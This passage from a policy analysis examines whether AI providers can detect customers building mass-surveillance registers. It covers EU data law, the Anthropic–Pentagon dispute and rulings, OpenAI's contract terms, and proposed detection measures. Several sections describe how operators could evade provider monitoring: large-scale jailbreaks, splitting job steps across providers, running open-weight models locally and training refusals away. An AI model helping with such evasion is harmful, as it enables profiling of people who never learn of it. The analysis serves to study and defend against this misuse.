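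A controller can process data on political opinions, religion or health only under one of a short list of exceptions, and legitimate interest isn't one of them. One exception covers facts that people have clearly made public. It may apply to a post announcing support for a party, but it is unlikely to apply to a political leaning that a model inferred from complaints about traffic. A provider therefore has the weakest legal grounds for keeping the prompts most likely to expose a register.

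The law also requires a company to collect no more personal data than it needs and to delete the data when it no longer needs them. Those rules favour counters and short-lived labels over stored text. A company that gets people's data from someone else must normally inform those people, unless that would take disproportionate effort. A provider would almost certainly have to rely on that exception, since it may know the people in a register only by their handles.

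European customers can already limit what a provider sees. OpenAI requires anyone who wants their data stored in Europe to use zero retention or one of its other special retention settings.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, forbids governments to impose a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to search actively for illegal activity. It doesn't forbid voluntary monitoring or orders about specific content. Whether the ban protects model providers is unsettled, because the Act covers services that carry, cache or host information supplied by their users, whereas a model writes new text. A batch service that stores a customer's prompts and answers for 29 days looks more like hosting than a service that deletes them immediately does.

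If the ban applies, an EU country probably couldn't require providers to check every customer for surveillance, so detection would remain mostly voluntary. If it doesn't, a law requiring those checks would still have to respect the fundamental rights to privacy and data protection.

### Whether the store is worth building

The argument for keeping records is that they could help protect the people in the register, who usually don't know it exists. The provider may be the only outsider able to notice it. The operator already has these people's posts, so a copy that the provider deletes after 30 days adds a limited risk, while the register may be used against them for years.

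The case against monitoring is that it is itself mass surveillance. A provider that analyses every customer's prompts systematically examines information about very many people whom nobody individually suspects. Even if the provider has good intentions, a thief could steal the records and misuse them, or a government could demand them and do the same. The detector could also be repurposed, since a classifier that finds customers compiling lists of protesters needs only a small change to find customers organising a protest.

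Keeping everyone's text seems hard to justify just to detect surveillance, because a provider often can't tell a security bureau from a political scientist even with complete prompts. A provider could instead keep a counter for every account and store text only after an account passes the limit. If 20,000 of a million customers do so, as assumed earlier, the other 98% would have no text stored for this purpose. The provider would miss little by waiting, since a 30-day job that passes the limit in seven hours leaves more than 29 days of calls to examine.

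OpenAI's Safety Retention already works somewhat like this. It keeps only what classifiers flag, for particular customers and models, and OpenAI notifies those customers in writing beforehand. The notice is fair to an innocent customer, but it gives a surveillance operator time to move the job elsewhere. Like the monitor proposed earlier, the counter would miss the government news briefings and Lakana 360.

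## What can a provider see when the customer is a government or runs the model itself?

A provider can count people or compare calls only if it can see the calls. From March 2025, the Pentagon used special versions of Claude, called Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's business partners. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't read the military's prompts or access the risk scores that Claude Gov recorded for them, and the software that recorded the scores couldn't block anything.

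Anthropic's terms for this work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, a prohibition the court called "a purely contractual limit". If an analyst had used Claude Gov to build a register of a million Americans, Anthropic could not have seen the queries to count them.

### How the dispute developed

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

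The biggest obstacle in Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon was data that the government can buy. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites a New York Times report that the Pentagon wanted to collect and analyse commercial bulk data on Americans, such as location and web browsing records. Anthropic would have let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude on unclassified commercial data. Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, called Amodei a liar but essentially confirmed this account. He wrote that Anthropic had wanted to stop the military from using any public database, which would hurt military readiness. US agencies maintain that they can buy commercial data without a warrant, so limiting Claude to "lawful" uses would not have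 excluded this data.

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept. Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems. He made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws.

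One of the Pentagon's reasons matters to anyone who hopes to detect surveillance by asking how a model is being used. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record connect the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Michael still wrote that the episode had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

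A provider that can't see a customer's queries can still ask what they are for. In this case, the Pentagon treated a question as evidence that the provider was a risk, which gives other providers a reason not to ask.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the two designations in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set one aside. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that Anthropic had no way to access, alter or shut down a model it had already delivered.

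On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic had argued that it has no remote off switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't stay on old versions forever.

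The majority also held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology industry association, quotes the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, as saying that this would make a contractor a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Anthropic could argue that it wasn't able to enforce them. But a provider with a working surveillance monitor that can block calls would be both willing and able, so on Henderson's account of the ruling, better monitoring could increase its legal exposure.

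The Pentagon's side also has a reasonable argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier selling the military a critical system and then keeping control over lawful uses of it. An officer planning an operation needs to know that the software will work when it is needed, and a monitor with false positives makes that less certain.

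On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Until the court acts, the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems.

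### The companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms

On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to put their AI on its classified networks. Oracle joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) says the Pentagon described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". A Reuters story in Hiru News, *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, mentions a report that Google's deal allows "any lawful government purpose".

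Outsiders know little about the limits in these contracts. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails. OpenAI has published part of an earlier agreement, so the published terms are the best evidence of what a provider can get the Pentagon to accept.

OpenAI announced that agreement as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and published extracts on 28 February. The main clause in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". The original surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities", where "these authorities" are the existing laws listed in the contract. Transformer pointed out that monitoring under almost any constraint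 would not count as "unconstrained", and that the government might not regard purchased data as private.

OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language to their agreement on 2 March. Under it, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The Pentagon also understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including with personal data bought commercially. As written, this covers the data that Anthropic and the Pentagon had argued over. OpenAI also says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, can't use its services without a new agreement.

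EFF, a US digital rights group, objects to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". For years the government has maintained that it collects Americans' messages only incidentally, while targeting foreigners. A monitor also can't determine intent from a batch of posts. An analyst who deliberately profiles 50,000 Americans could make the same model calls as one who processes a foreign dataset that happens to include 50,000 Americans, and the facts that would show which occurred may be classified.

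It is also unclear whether OpenAI may block a job that the Pentagon considers lawful. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack, the classifiers and other safeguards it runs around the model. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert quoted in Transformer, asks, "If the safety stack blocks a lawful use, which provision controls?" She says the answer depends on contract language that nobody has made public.

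OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to end the contract. Tillipman notes that a government contractor usually can't end a contract just because the government broke the terms, although OpenAI may have negotiated a broader right. Without that right, OpenAI could detect surveillance and still have to keep supplying the model while it argued in court.

### Would OpenAI notice?

The Pentagon uses OpenAI's models only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers itself. In addition to its legal claim, the company says this setup lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will also be involved.

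This is a large improvement on Claude Gov, because software under OpenAI's control can examine the calls, but access alone isn't enough to recognise surveillance. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify whether the classifiers compare calls with one another, how long anyone keeps the prompts, or who reads the alerts. If the classifiers check each call separately, they will pass a neutral form with a field for politics, whether or not the network is classified.

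Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, defended the deal in a personal post on Windows on Theory, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He concedes that no safety stack can be perfect, but argues that an imperfect one can still prevent mass surveillance because the surveillance is "mass". OpenAI plans to deploy gradually, starting with the least risky and most familiar work. Barak thinks companies should use evaluations to track the risk of mass surveillance, as they do for the risk that models will help with bioweapons or hacking.

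Readers replied that the Pentagon could jailbreak the model by wording requests so that it ignores its safety rules. One added that the Pentagon may legally do this if the contract doesn't forbid it, and that OpenAI might never find out if it doesn't store prompts. Barak answered that the Pentagon would have to use jailbreaks at a large scale without anyone detecting them, not just succeed once.

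This answers that particular worry well, as the million-person job priced earlier shows. The job takes two million calls. If every call needed a jailbreak and OpenAI noticed only one in 10,000, it would still notice about 200.

Another critic replied that jailbreaks weren't the main concern, because the surveillance might be indistinguishable from ordinary data analysis. If so, the Pentagon wouldn't need to trick the model. The S2T case supports this, since Anthropic reported no refusals there. Without jailbreaks to detect, the provider wouldn't get the 200 detections, and the earlier calculation on volume showed that repeating one ordinary form two million times adds little evidence.

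The same critic allowed that large-scale patterns of use might give the activity away. But that would be quite unlike catching a request for help with a weapon, and nobody had tried it. A classified system that keeps no prompts, with no real contractual remedy if detection failed, seemed to the critic a rough place for a first attempt. (The critics assumed that OpenAI wouldn't retain prompts, which the published terms don't settle.)

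Barak agreed that surveillance would need different methods from biology or hacking, but thought the same general process of evaluating risk and building safeguards would work. Barak was also glad to be avoiding the intelligence agencies for now, because their permitted work might be harder to tell apart from surveillance. The critic then asked how likely it was that OpenAI could prevent legal mass surveillance if the Pentagon acted in bad faith and planned it. The critic thought even 50% confidence would be a big stretch.

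An example in Barak's own post supports the critics. In it, AI agents have replaced the staff of the US tax authority, and the authority's leaders order investigations of their political enemies. Each agent would handle one ordinary audit and might have no way of knowing why that taxpayer was chosen. The abuse would be visible only in the full list of people audited, and only to someone who knew their politics.

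The critics seem right about classifiers that look for suspicious calls. A monitor that counted the people being analysed would do better, but it would raise many false alarms at the Pentagon, which has more than two million service members and civilian employees. A job that summarised their medical records every month would involve a huge number of people, a sensitive attribute and nearly the same names each time. A reviewer with a security clearance could probably dismiss that alarm quickly, but would find it harder to judge a job labelled "force protection" that profiles everyone who posts online from near a military base.

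Barak's case therefore relies partly on the Pentagon acting in good faith. The post describes the contract as important because it is a shared understanding of what the models will and won't do. One reader compared this to a lease. A tenant and landlord may both understand that the landlord will fix the dishwasher, but the tenant needs the written terms if the landlord doesn't fix it.

### People outside the United States

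The limits that Anthropic defended and OpenAI negotiated protect Americans. Irion (2026) points out in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* that US law gives people abroad far less protection, and that the companies' limits make the same distinction. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence. A register of the politics of everyone in Lyon could therefore have complied with the surveillance limits in both companies' terms.

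Barak considers domestic surveillance more dangerous because a government has unique power over the people who live under it. That is true of arrest and prosecution, but less so of a military operating abroad. Irion mentions the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls. In that case, the people under surveillance were not Israeli citizens. She wants binding international rules and thinks the EU should insist that its citizens' data get the same safeguards as Americans' data.

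A limit based on nationality is also harder to monitor than a general one, because people rarely mention their citizenship in posts. Someone who writes in German from Berlin may be an American. To enforce the limit, the provider would have to infer each person's nationality, which is itself extra profiling. To enforce a limit that covered everyone, the provider would need only the number of people and the fields in the form.

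### Other places a provider can't see

How much a provider can see depends mainly on whose computers run the model:

| Arrangement | Who can examine the calls | What the model's maker can do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own API | The provider, for as long as it has the text | Count, compare, block and ban |
| Resale through a cloud company or contractor | The reseller, and the maker only if their contract allows it | Ask the reseller to investigate |
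| OpenAI's classified cloud | OpenAI's classifiers, and possibly its cleared staff | Block calls, unless the contract overrides this |
| Claude Gov | The Pentagon and its contractors | Set terms, and decline to supply the next version |
| Open-weight model on the customer's computers | The customer | Almost nothing after the download |

Resale splits knowledge of how a model is used among several companies. An analyst might use a contractor's search tool that calls a model trained by an AI company and hosted by a cloud company. The contractor knows the project and the cloud company handles the traffic, but the AI company may see neither. This resembles the money-transfer business whose agents each saw one payment, except that no single company is responsible for combining the information. As a condition of resale, the AI company could require the cloud company to run a people counter and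 report any account that passes the limit. On a classified network, though, even the count might be secret.

Customers can also divide a workload among rival providers. The Pentagon's May announcement presented using several suppliers as a way to avoid dependence on one. That is sensible, but it also means that no supplier need see a whole job. Dividing a list of people among providers doesn't hide much by itself, though. If eight providers each handled an eighth of a million-person register, each would still see 125,000 people, well over a limit of 10,000.

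Dividing the steps between providers works much better. Suppose one provider's model matches posts to phone records, and another's fills in the form about politics. Under the rule proposed earlier, a reviewer looks at a large workload in which the customer asks for a sensitive attribute and either joins sources or follows the same people over time. Neither provider would send the job to a reviewer, because the first sees no request for a sensitive attribute, and the second sees only one source and no repeated coverage of the same people.

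Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy of an open-weight model, because its maker publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. No calls go back to the maker, so there is no provider to monitor them. Reflection, one of the Pentagon's eight suppliers, is a startup that makes open-source AI, according to the German broadcaster DW. Models run locally are why Anthropic's ban didn't stop Lakana 360, the Malian phone-monitoring platform.

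Bulk profiling doesn't require the newest models or a large data centre. GPT-4o and other models from 2024 and 2025 did most of the matching and inference in the experiments described earlier. Spread over 30 days, the million-person job requires reading about 1,500 tokens and writing about 770 per second, which a single server running a small model could probably handle. Running it locally might cost more than the $700 a provider would charge, but an operator who wants secrecy would likely accept the extra cost.

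Irion argues that only brakes built into the model would reliably deter mass surveillance, and that companies have commercial reasons not to add them. A built-in brake would stay with the model wherever it ran. But it would assess each call without access to the million others, so it would have to either fill in the form for everyone, including those conducting surveillance, or refuse every pollster too. The owner of an open-weight model can also train the refusals away.

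When a company installs a closed model on a customer's premises, it can no longer see the calls to the model, even though the weights stay unpublished. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a Claude model, once delivered, stays the same until someone replaces it. After delivery, Anthropic has influence only when the customer wants a newer version. That might matter to a military that needs the best available model, but an operator that only needs forms filled in can keep using the old one for years.

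### What providers and governments could still do

Providers could share signs of surveillance, as they already do for campaigns to copy their models. The most useful sign would probably be a fingerprint of the instructions, since a profiling job repeats them in every call. Two providers could exchange fingerprints of the prompts that pushed accounts over the limit, without sharing any of the posts being analyzed. This would catch an operator who sends the same instructions to both, but providers would need a different check for an operator who gives each of them a different step of the job.

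The people counters could provide one. Suppose two providers each have an account that covers 600,000 people, and their merged counters show only 650,000 different people. Then about 550,000 people appear in both accounts, which would be unlikely if the customers were unrelated. The providers would have to use the same secret key and see the same names or handles. Because a shared key lets either company test names against the other's counters, they should probably compare only accounts that a reviewer already suspects.

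OpenAI expects to join a Pentagon working group that includes AI companies, cloud providers and department officials. Members could agree there on such checks for classified work. But the Pentagon will convene the group, so companies may be reluctant to discuss there whether the Pentagon is breaking their terms.

A contract can also provide for audits. Claude Gov already recorded risk scores that Anthropic couldn't read. A future contract could give those scores, along with a count of the people profiled, to cleared auditors outside the unit doing the work. The provider would learn only how many jobs the auditors examined and how many broke the terms. The FBI's record, described earlier, suggests outside auditors are worth having. The contract should also state what the provider may do about a violation, so the parties don't have to settle that during a dispute.

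Cleared staff are most useful on systems they help build. An engineer who reads the specification for a surveillance system will understand its purpose much sooner than a classifier could detect it from the system's calls. The same engineer may learn nothing about a job that analysts run without help, and one of Barak's critics expected that the Pentagon wouldn't mention such a job. Staff who did notice something couldn't publish it, but they could take it to an inspector general or a congressional committee. Before signing a contract, a provider should find out whether it protects staff who do so.

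Of these measures, only legislation applies whichever model an agency uses. A reader asked Barak what would stop the Pentagon from switching to another supplier or an open model within a year, and Barak agreed that the law should catch up with AI. EFF also wants enforceable legal limits and argues that the public shouldn't have to rely on company executives or Pentagon officials to protect its privacy. A limit set by Congress would also avoid much of Thayer's objection, because no supplier would be deciding what the military may do.

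Congress could, for example, require agencies to get court approval before using AI to profile Americans in bulk from purchased data. It would also have to require agencies to log these jobs and let auditors read the logs, because when an agency runs the model itself, nobody else would have a record of them.
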